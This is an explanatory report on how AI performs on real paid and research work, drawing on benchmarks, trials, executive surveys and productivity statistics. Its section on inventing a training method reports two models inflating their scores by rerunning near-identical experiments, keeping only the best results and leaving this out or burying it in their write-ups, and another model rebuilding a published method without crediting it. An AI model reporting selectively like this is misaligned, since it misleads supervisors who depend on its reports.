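The slowest and most expensive part of drug development comes later, when researchers test whether a drug is safe and effective in people. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Many fail because blocking the chosen protein does not help patients or because the drug causes harm elsewhere in the body, and researchers can predict little about either problem from the protein's shape.

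Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and better predictions turn a year of early laboratory work into a day. Patients would get the drug about a year sooner, which is 8% of the development time. If AI instead helped researchers choose better targets, so that two in ten drugs succeeded in trials rather than one, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Choosing better targets would require predicting what happens in a patient's body, for which researchers have far less data than they had for protein shapes.

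## How AI performs on real paid and research work

Few people prove theorems or hunt for software flaws for a living, so researchers also test AI on tasks from more ordinary jobs. They give the tasks to an AI agent and have a person judge the results as a client or employer would. Makers of standard benchmarks usually choose tasks that a program can score. Tests based on real jobs are slower and more expensive, and the judges sometimes disagree. But a human judge can notice things that an automatic test misses, such as a chart too cluttered to read.

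### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is built from 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues published the first results in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. That is an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. The median project is much smaller, at about 11.5 hours and $200, according to Scale AI, the data company that runs the grading.

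The AI agent gets the client's brief and files, works alone and hands in a finished product. Human evaluators compare that product with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
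| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

The last score comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So one model is far ahead of the others, and a typical leading model still fails about four in five projects.

Better models explain only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the set-up behind the GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scores. Each agent had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client, and the first kept revising until the client was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center found that this review process improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

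Often only someone who knows the trade can see the failures. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a misshapen block. AI models still could not transcribe music or test a video game by playing it in real time. These examples date from the summer, and Fable 5.2 may no longer have some of these problems.

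The AI succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took the freelancer longer, so METR's time horizon does not work here, just as it did not for questions about videos. Across these trades, the kind of work matters more than how long it takes a person. Current models can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at short jobs that depend on hearing or quick reactions.

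Failed attempts also cost money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full allowance, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in model fees, compared with an average price of about $600 for the human version. The real cost was lower because many attempts stopped before the limit, but that figure leaves out the time a client would spend finding the acceptable ones.

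Human grading is also expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. It tuned the judge to match the human verdicts on four older models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models nearly correctly. Checking a 3D model requires operating 3D software, which agents are bad at, so an AI judge can miss the same defects that the AI worker missed.

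### Office tasks and missing occupations

AI scores much higher on GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and engineering, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

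At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. During the same months, no model reached 5% on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests count a tie with a professional as a success.

Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. GDPval tasks mainly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the request supplies the relevant facts. Freelance projects more often involve sound, video or 3D design, and the agent has to use several programs to complete them. GPT-5.4's 83% is good evidence that models can write a competent professional document when someone has specified its contents. It provides little evidence about whether they could do the whole job, because a lawyer, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and decide which brief to write.

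Across the field, benchmark tasks are a poor sample of paid work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks, to the 1,016 occupations in a US government database. The benchmarks concentrated on programming, while most employment and pay are in other kinds of work. Average scores on these benchmarks can therefore rise quickly without AI getting much better at the tasks most people do.

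GDPval and the Remote Labor Index fill part of this gap. However, Scale AI says the index uses freelance jobs because each is self-contained, with a clear brief and a price. Work goes to freelancers partly because a client can describe it to a stranger. Toner's colleague manages a research centre's finances, and that job would be hard to hand over in this way.

### The daily work of a research group

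Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' tasks, which are less self-contained (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The tasks included planning a research project and designing a graphic, and the models had to meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff. Reviewers checked each result against a list of what a good result must include or get right. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the items.

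Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. A model that scored 65% may have met the easier items, so a person could have more than 35% of the work left to do. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1, for example, was given many of Epoch AI's charts and still produced a crowded one.

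Astra's most revealing mistake came in a pilot experiment it ran on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The program had run correctly and produced numbers, so an automatic test could easily have passed it, but anyone who relied on the conclusion would have been misled.

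The test somewhat understates progress because Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work. If evaluators drop every task that AI masters, only the tasks it fails will remain. Still, newer models have not mastered the remaining tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

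### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks from OpenAI's staff without human help. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

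Success rates also vary greatly by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models and serving them to users. Some of this difference may come from what counts as success. If nothing goes wrong in a training run, an agent may succeed by correctly reporting no problems, whereas serving code has to work and run fast in a large existing system.

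OpenAI had described an earlier version of the method in September, in another report titled *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Either choice could make the agents look better than they are. The Center for AI Safety's experience shows that an AI judge can overrate work, and the uncertain cases may include many of the tasks that called for judgement. Counting only successes achieved without help could instead make the agents look less useful than they are, since an agent that needed one correction may still have saved its user hours. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

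OpenAI's researchers value the agents despite the failures. In a survey for the November report, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them. The choice was hypothetical, and the researchers' employer sells the product, but the median researcher's agents did use $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay.

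Most of that use is for carrying out work, and people still choose the direction. OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on longer and higher-level tasks, but that high-level planning was a minimal share of what they wrote.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI has tested whether a model can do a whole research project, including coming up with the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares methods devised by AI models with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had no prior exposure to the SDPO paper, were each instructed to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and no internet access.

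On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But the method slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no useful improvement.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting only the best scores. Their written reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A supervisor would therefore have had to check all the work, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

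Models that already knew about SDPO did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the original when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So at least some of the difficulty is in carrying out an idea, which is surprising given how well these models do on programming tests.

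This test uses only one invention, SDPO, which is hard to match because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, while most ideas that human researchers try do not. A fairer comparison would give several people the same computing budget and instructions, and count how many found anything as good as SDPO. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a new training method on demand, but it can't show how far they were from an ordinary researcher.

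### Benchmark horizons and company records

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart of rising time horizons often imply that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Naam argues that the companies' own records contradict that reading.

Naam compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmarks predict. METR cannot reliably measure the longest task lengths, so he estimates them from ECI scores. For models of the same ability, the benchmark-based length is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark-based length is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

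A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates gives a similar answer. It places each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's logistic curve through the two points:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
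| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, between METR's long-run estimate of seven months and its latest one of 3.6. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. This fits Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly than forecast. However, the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been about 24 minutes, and at 37% it would have been about 10 minutes.

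One of three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the ECI may be the wrong index for the comparison. Converting an index into hours adds error, especially beyond the range that METR has measured. But a gap remains without the conversion. METR measured a 50% horizon of 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. At the usual slope, this implies an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours, or 12 times OpenAI's figure. Even if the true 80% horizon were half as long, Opus 4.6 would be well ahead of what newer models achieve at OpenAI.

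Another objection is that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of both companies. Such a lead could affect the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's results with the best model from any company. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because Naam matched the models by ability for that comparison. Anthropic's public models also had no large lead in Epoch AI's workplace tests, where Fable 5.1 and Astra tied. Its unreleased models might do better, but only Anthropic's own records could show whether they do.

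The objection about impossible tasks is much stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do, such as finding the bug in an experiment that failed because the idea was wrong. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's usual slope, this alone makes the 80% horizon 2.2 times shorter. If 19% are impossible, the agent has to succeed on nearly 99% of the others, and the horizon becomes 32 times shorter, which would account for almost all of Naam's gap.

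Impossible tasks have much less effect on the horizon at 50% success. If 19% of tasks were impossible, that horizon would shorten by less than half. On the same rough assumptions, the gap at 50% success is about 15-fold, so something else must explain most of it.

One possible explanation for the remaining gap is that METR and OpenAI estimate human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows it well. When METR compared newcomers with insiders on a few of its own software problems in 2025, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates do assume an insider, this difference could explain much of the gap.

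The records are also hard to interpret because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones. If 80% of requests are routine, its overall success rate is 76%. If users come to trust it with harder work and only 40% of requests are routine, the rate falls to 48%, even though the agent is as good as before. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign, and it reported in September that they were delegating more ambitious work. The slow growth at 80% success may therefore understate how much the models improved. But researchers may also hold back tasks they expect an agent to do badly, in which case the records overstate how well it would do across all their work.

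Naam is therefore right that an employer cannot infer from a benchmark horizon how long a task an agent can do unsupervised, and the records of two companies support him. The figure of 33 is much less reliable as a measure of how far benchmarks exaggerate ability, because nobody knows how often a capable person would succeed with the same written request and no chance to ask questions. Part of the gap may reflect how hard the requests were to fulfil.

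### What goes wrong in real work

A benchmark task has to contain everything needed to solve it, but a request from a colleague usually leaves something out. Some of what the agent needs exists only in people's heads, as in the job of Toner's colleague. This helps explain why models do so well on GDPval, whose tasks come with the relevant background, and worse on serving code, which has to fit a large system that many people have built.

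Real work is also messier, and the first sign of an error may be a slightly odd result. Astra's experiment failed when Astra treated a result caused by its own faulty set-up as a discovery. Benchmarks with fixed inputs and known answers rarely test whether a model would recognize an odd result as a possible error.

AI-written code can also pass every test and still not be ready to use. In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR reviewed the work as a whole and found none of it ready to merge. The code that passed still needed 20 to 30 minutes of a person's time on average, because it lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was poorly written. The model is now very old and the sample is small, but the study of SWE-bench repairs described earlier found the same kind of problem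 with later models.

Reliability matters most when tasks depend on one another. An agent that succeeds on 80% of single steps will get through ten in a row only 11% of the time. At 95% per step the chance is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. A person can break the chain by checking each step, but checking takes time. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes a share c of the time needed to do the task, that the agent succeeds with probability p, and that the person has to redo every failure from scratch. The total time, compared with doing the task alone, is:

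c + (1 − p)

The agent saves time only if its success rate, p, is greater than c, the time spent checking its work as a fraction of the time needed to do it. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, an agent with OpenAI's 79% success rate for monitoring cuts the total time by 54%. The saving falls to 21% at the 46% success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks, and to zero at the 25% rate for serving code. The formula underestimates the saving when failed attempts leave something useful behind, and overestimates it when agents hide their mistakes. Omissions like Sol's, which left out its repeated runs, raise c because a supervisor who can't trust the summary has to read everything.

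## What trials and surveys of workers and firms show

The agents in the previous section mostly worked alone, but people who use AI at work usually do part of a task with it and the rest themselves. To measure how much this helps, researchers compare workers who have AI with similar workers who don't, or ask workers and managers what has changed. Most trials find large time savings on single tasks, while most managers see no effect on their firms. Both can be true because saving an hour on a task doesn't necessarily increase what a firm sells.

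### Early trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In a staggered rollout, a company gives its staff a new tool at different times, so researchers can compare those who have it with those still waiting. The table gives the best-known early results, as reported in Hazan's *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (2026) and The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*.

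| Work | Participants | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 agents at a large software company | 14% more problems solved per hour |
| Professional writing | Professionals doing set writing tasks | 40% less time, 18% better quality |
| Consulting exercises | 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group | 12% more tasks, done 25% faster |
| A set programming exercise | Programmers using GitHub Copilot | 56% faster |
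| Everyday programming | Developers at Microsoft, Accenture and one other large company | 26% more tasks completed |

The customer-support study followed a staggered rollout, and the others were experiments. In customer support, novices and less skilled agents improved by 35%, while the most experienced hardly improved, apparently because the assistant passed on what the best agents already knew. But on a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, the consultants who used it were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer than those who didn't.

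The models in these studies are now very old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The studies also measured tasks that are easy to count, such as closed support cases, and closing cases 14% faster does not necessarily raise a company's earnings by 14%.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

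The slowdown may occur only among people who know their code very well and so have the least to gain from help. The mistaken belief matters beyond this group because much of the other evidence about AI at work comes from people's own estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results for ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

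| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original programmers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these figures alone do not show that AI saved any time. METR thinks it probably did, and by more than estimated, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

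Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving across all ten is 20%, but if the programmer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Other problems arose after tasks had entered the trial. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was hard to tell how long the first task took. METR is now changing the design. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while, and assigning fixed tasks would stop them from choosing which ones to submit.

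### Faster work and more valuable work

METR (2026) also tried to estimate the gain using 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff programming with an agent in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Compared with the time the staff spent, these estimates implied that they worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks.

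The range covers only work that people chose to give to the agent, and it probably exaggerates the gain even for that work. In an analysis of the code behind OpenAI's Codex, Epoch AI explains that some AI-written code would have been too expensive to produce by hand. Without AI, engineers would have skipped it or built something simpler, so AI saved them fewer hours than writing that code by hand would have taken.

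METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about value gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times.

A hypothetical week shows how both answers can be true. A researcher spends 30 hours on ordinary work and 10 hours using AI to build interactive charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 120 hours without AI instead of 40, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as 30 hours of ordinary work, the 40-hour week has produced as much value as 60 hours of ordinary work, or 1.5 times as much as before.

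Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

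### Where the saved time goes

Hazan cites a study by the software company Workday, which found that reviewing and correcting AI output takes up 37% to 40% of the time AI saves. If AI saves five hours on writing a report, checking and correcting it may take two of those hours.

Workers in an Epoch AI survey used 66% of AI outputs with minor or no revisions and made more extensive revisions to another 27%. How much they edited was not consistently related to how much time they said they had saved. Heavily editing a draft can still be much quicker than starting from nothing.

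When one worker saves time by using AI, another may have to check the output. The Decoder describes a survey in which 40% of workers had received AI-generated material in the past month that looked fine but had little substance. Each case took up nearly two hours of their time on average. A trial that timed only the sender would show a gain, even if the recipient lost more time than the sender saved.

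Relying on AI may also leave workers less skilled later. In an Anthropic study, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who relied heavily on AI finished slightly sooner but did 17% worse on a test of what they had learned. Programmers who asked the AI for explanations learned much more than those who had it do the work.

Time saved on one task can also be lost waiting for a colleague. If a new product feature takes ten weeks, and programmers spend three of them writing code, halving the coding time brings the feature out 15% sooner. The other seven weeks may go on deciding what to build, getting approval and testing. The workplace consultant Brian Elliott says in *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) that AI has sped up writing code, but companies take as long as ever to work out what to do with it. Fear of liability also slows companies down. Banks, for example,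 worry about having to pay when an AI agent buys something a customer didn't want.

A randomised trial tracked the working patterns of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies instead of timing them on set tasks. According to The Decoder, active users of Microsoft's AI assistant spent about two hours less per week on email in the second half of the six-month study. They also worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no clear sign that the saved time went into other tasks.

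Employees may have good reason not to mention the time AI saves them. Someone who admits that a five-hour job now takes three may get more work. The free time benefits the employee but doesn't increase the employer's output.

### Online chores and leisure

At home, people can keep all the time they save. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studied browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. It separated leisure from "productive" activity, which Stanford (2026) describes as anything people do online that isn't purely for enjoyment, such as looking for a job, planning a trip or buying detergent.

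People may start using ChatGPT when their lives change, for instance when they begin a course, so comparing households that use it with those that don't would be misleading. Blank and colleagues instead used each household's online activity in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to estimate how useful a chatbot would have been for it. They predicted ChatGPT adoption from this estimate and compared households with high and low predictions. The method works only if, after accounting for other differences such as income, age and region, the 2021 browsing affects later leisure only through ChatGPT.

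By this method, adopting ChatGPT multiplied the time households spent on leisure sites by about 4.5. Their time on productive tasks, including time in ChatGPT, did not change. They mainly used ChatGPT for chores, judging by the sites they visited within half an hour of using it. Blank and colleagues conclude that it made online chores 76% to 176% more efficient and that households took the benefit as leisure. A 100% gain would mean doing twice as many chores in an hour.

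Blank and colleagues calculated that efficiency gain from a model of how households divide their time, because the data cover how long people spent on a site but not what they got done. Their estimate of a large rise in leisure is also sensitive to small errors. A household one standard deviation above average on the usefulness estimate was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The method attributes the whole difference in leisure to that one extra adopter in every 40 households, so it multiplies the difference, and any error in it, by about 40.

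The study also doesn't show where the extra leisure came from. If households spent as long on chores as before, their extra leisure on the computer must have replaced something the study does not cover, perhaps time on a phone or away from screens. The study is therefore better evidence that AI helps with chores than of exactly how much time it frees.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February, reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The executives answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped to recruit most of them and check who they were.

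| | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who see no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Average effect on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Executives who see no effect on employment | over 90% | 63% |
| Average effect on employment | about zero | −0.7% |

The survey asked how AI had "affected the volume of sales per employee in your business". Executives chose between no effect, a rise or fall of less than 5%, and a rise or fall of more than 5%. This wording probably misses many small improvements. If AI lets the finance department close the accounts in three days instead of five, the firm may not sell any more. An executive who believes AI has raised sales per employee by half a percent might also reasonably choose "no effect".

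To calculate averages, Yotzov and colleagues counted every smaller change as 2.5% and every larger one as 7.5%. The 12% of executives who expect a large productivity gain therefore contribute 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4% forecast. If they actually expect an average gain of 15%, the forecast would be about 2.3%. The survey is much better at showing that most executives expect little than at measuring how much the optimists expect.

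To answer these surveys, executives also have to estimate how much their firm would have sold without AI, which they can't observe. Yotzov and colleagues show that these executives predict their firm's sales and employment fairly well, but a finance director can predict next year's sales correctly without knowing how much of the growth is due to AI. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes a study that found no measurable link between productivity and managers' optimism about AI.

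US executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, while US workers who answered the same questions expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Both forecasts can't be right for the same firms, and executives have more say over hiring.

A newer version of the survey suggests that the effects are growing. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, reports that executives think AI has added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years and expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. The earlier survey's averages work out to about 0.1 and 0.5 points a year. Their estimate of the past effect has roughly doubled, though some of the change could come from differences between the two groups of firms.

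Another survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, finds gains in labour productivity at US firms, especially in finance and highly skilled services. It covered 734 senior financial executives, according to a column by its authors published by the Japanese research institute RIETI. The difference between the two surveys is smaller than it sounds, because the four-country survey also found a positive average. A few firms with noticeable gains can raise the average even when nine in ten report none.

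### Records of pay, hours and sales

Official records avoid the problem of mistaken beliefs. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' survey answers about chatbot use to records of their pay and hours. The Decoder reports that they found no effect on pay or hours two years after chatbots arrived, and could largely rule out effects above 2%. They did find changes in workers' tasks and in movement between occupations.

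This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not quickly change Danish pay or hours, but weaker evidence about productivity, because someone who finishes early and spends the afternoon on something else has the same recorded hours and salary as before. The data also end in 2024, before agents were widely used.

A study of European firms by Aldasoro and colleagues found a clearer gain. According to The Decoder, adopting AI raised labour productivity by an average of 4%, with no short-term fall in employment. The effect was stronger in medium-sized and large firms, and in firms that had also invested in software, data and training.

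The 4% is the gain from adopting AI, whereas the executive survey's 0.29% is an average over all firms, including those that don't use it. That explains only part of the difference, since 69% of the surveyed firms used AI. Studies like this also have to separate AI's effect on firms from existing differences between firms that adopt it and firms that don't. Yotzov and colleagues found that productive UK firms were more likely to use AI, so in a plain comparison, AI users would appear more productive even if AI had no effect.

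### How much people use AI

Light use may be the simplest reason why firms see so little effect. The executives in the four-country survey personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Yotzov and colleagues estimated that average from answers given in ranges: 28% did not use AI at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. They counted the last group as 7.5 hours. If that group averaged 15 hours, the overall average would be about two.

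US employees reported using AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week. If AI makes someone work 1.5 times as fast during those hours, it saves 54 minutes, or a little over 2% of a 40-hour week. Even at three times the speed, it would save 9%, before subtracting any time spent checking its output. The Decoder cites survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which users saved 5.4% of their working hours. The average saving across all workers, including those who don't use AI, was 1.4%.

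More recent figures still show limited use. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a nationally representative US survey to link AI use to detailed occupations and tasks. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Since people with nearly the same job differ so much in whether they use AI, the models' abilities can't be the only limit on use.

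The share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. In the executive survey, a firm counts as a user whether its staff use AI all day or one person occasionally writes a letter with it. The share also varies between surveys. In late 2025, 78% of US firms in the executive survey used AI, compared with 18% of businesses in a US Census Bureau survey. The executive survey gives large firms more weight and also counts robots and image-processing software.

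Ordinary firms use AI far less intensively than the heaviest users do. Orrell reports that some of the US executives expect to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $2,000 worth of AI in a single day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. Results from ordinary firms are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if most employees used AI as intensively as OpenAI's researchers do.

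Use is growing, however. Average AI use among UK executives rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year, and the share who did not use AI fell from 45% to 25%.

### New products and firms

Trials and surveys both start from work that already exists. In METR's trials, programmers had to describe each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. This made the comparison fair, but discouraged them from submitting projects that would be worth attempting only with AI. Those projects might be trivial or might become valuable new products.

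The executive survey covers established firms, so it misses jobs and sales at firms that don't exist yet. If a programmer leaves a large company and uses AI to build a competing product alone, a survey of the old employer might record only lower sales. Yotzov and colleagues note that Americans have been starting businesses at well above the pre-pandemic rate since 2021, and that a measure of new businesses likely to hire staff has risen further since early 2025. AI can't have started this boom, which began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it may have contributed to the later rise. To find out, researchers would need to follow new firms and record how they use AI from the beginning.

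## What national statistics show about productivity and jobs

National statistics cover output and hours across the whole economy, so they include the new firms that surveys miss. They show changes in productivity much more reliably than the causes of those changes. If US output per hour grows faster than usual, the cause could be AI, a year of strong demand or a revision to earlier data. Productivity growth has been respectable but not exceptional since ChatGPT appeared, and economists disagree about whether AI's effect is delayed or small.

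### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by a combination of labour and capital such as machines, buildings and software. Suppose a bakery buys an oven that increases its capital by 30%, and the same staff then bake 20% more bread in the same hours. Labour productivity has risen by 20%. If capital has a weight of 0.4, roughly its weight in the US figures, the bakery's combined inputs have risen by 11%, so TFP has risen by only 8%.

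Growth in labour productivity is therefore approximately the sum of three parts, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives for private US businesses outside farming:

| Percentage points of growth | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes in workers' age, education and sex | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity (parts may not add up because of rounding) | 3.0 | 2.2 |

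A company that installs AI chips adds to the first row. If its staff get more done with the equipment they already have, that adds to TFP. But TFP is whatever remains after accounting for the other two parts, so it also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and workers moving to more productive firms.

### Why one year's figure means little

TFP rose 3.9% in 2021 and fell 1.1% in 2022, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The pandemic and the recovery from it caused these swings by changing which businesses were open and who was working; American technology did not get worse in 2022. In a recession, for example, younger and less educated workers tend to lose their jobs first, so average output per hour can rise even if nobody still at work has become more productive.

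Productivity also rises when people and machines work harder. A restaurant can serve twice as many customers as usual on a Saturday night without finding a better way to cook. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a series that tries to remove this effect. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, reports that the adjusted figure grew just 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. The bank publishes it with its TFP data, so the closest official comparison is probably the 0.8% growth in TFP, not the 2.2% in labour productivity. The 0.2% is uncertain too, because the bank can't observe effort directly and has to infer it from things like changes in working hours.

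Productivity estimates also change after publication. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put labour productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8%. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the figure had fallen to 1.6% by August. For the first quarter of 2026, the Bureau reported 0.3% in June but had raised this to 0.8% by September. The estimate for the second quarter rose from 1.4% to 2.1% in the autumn.

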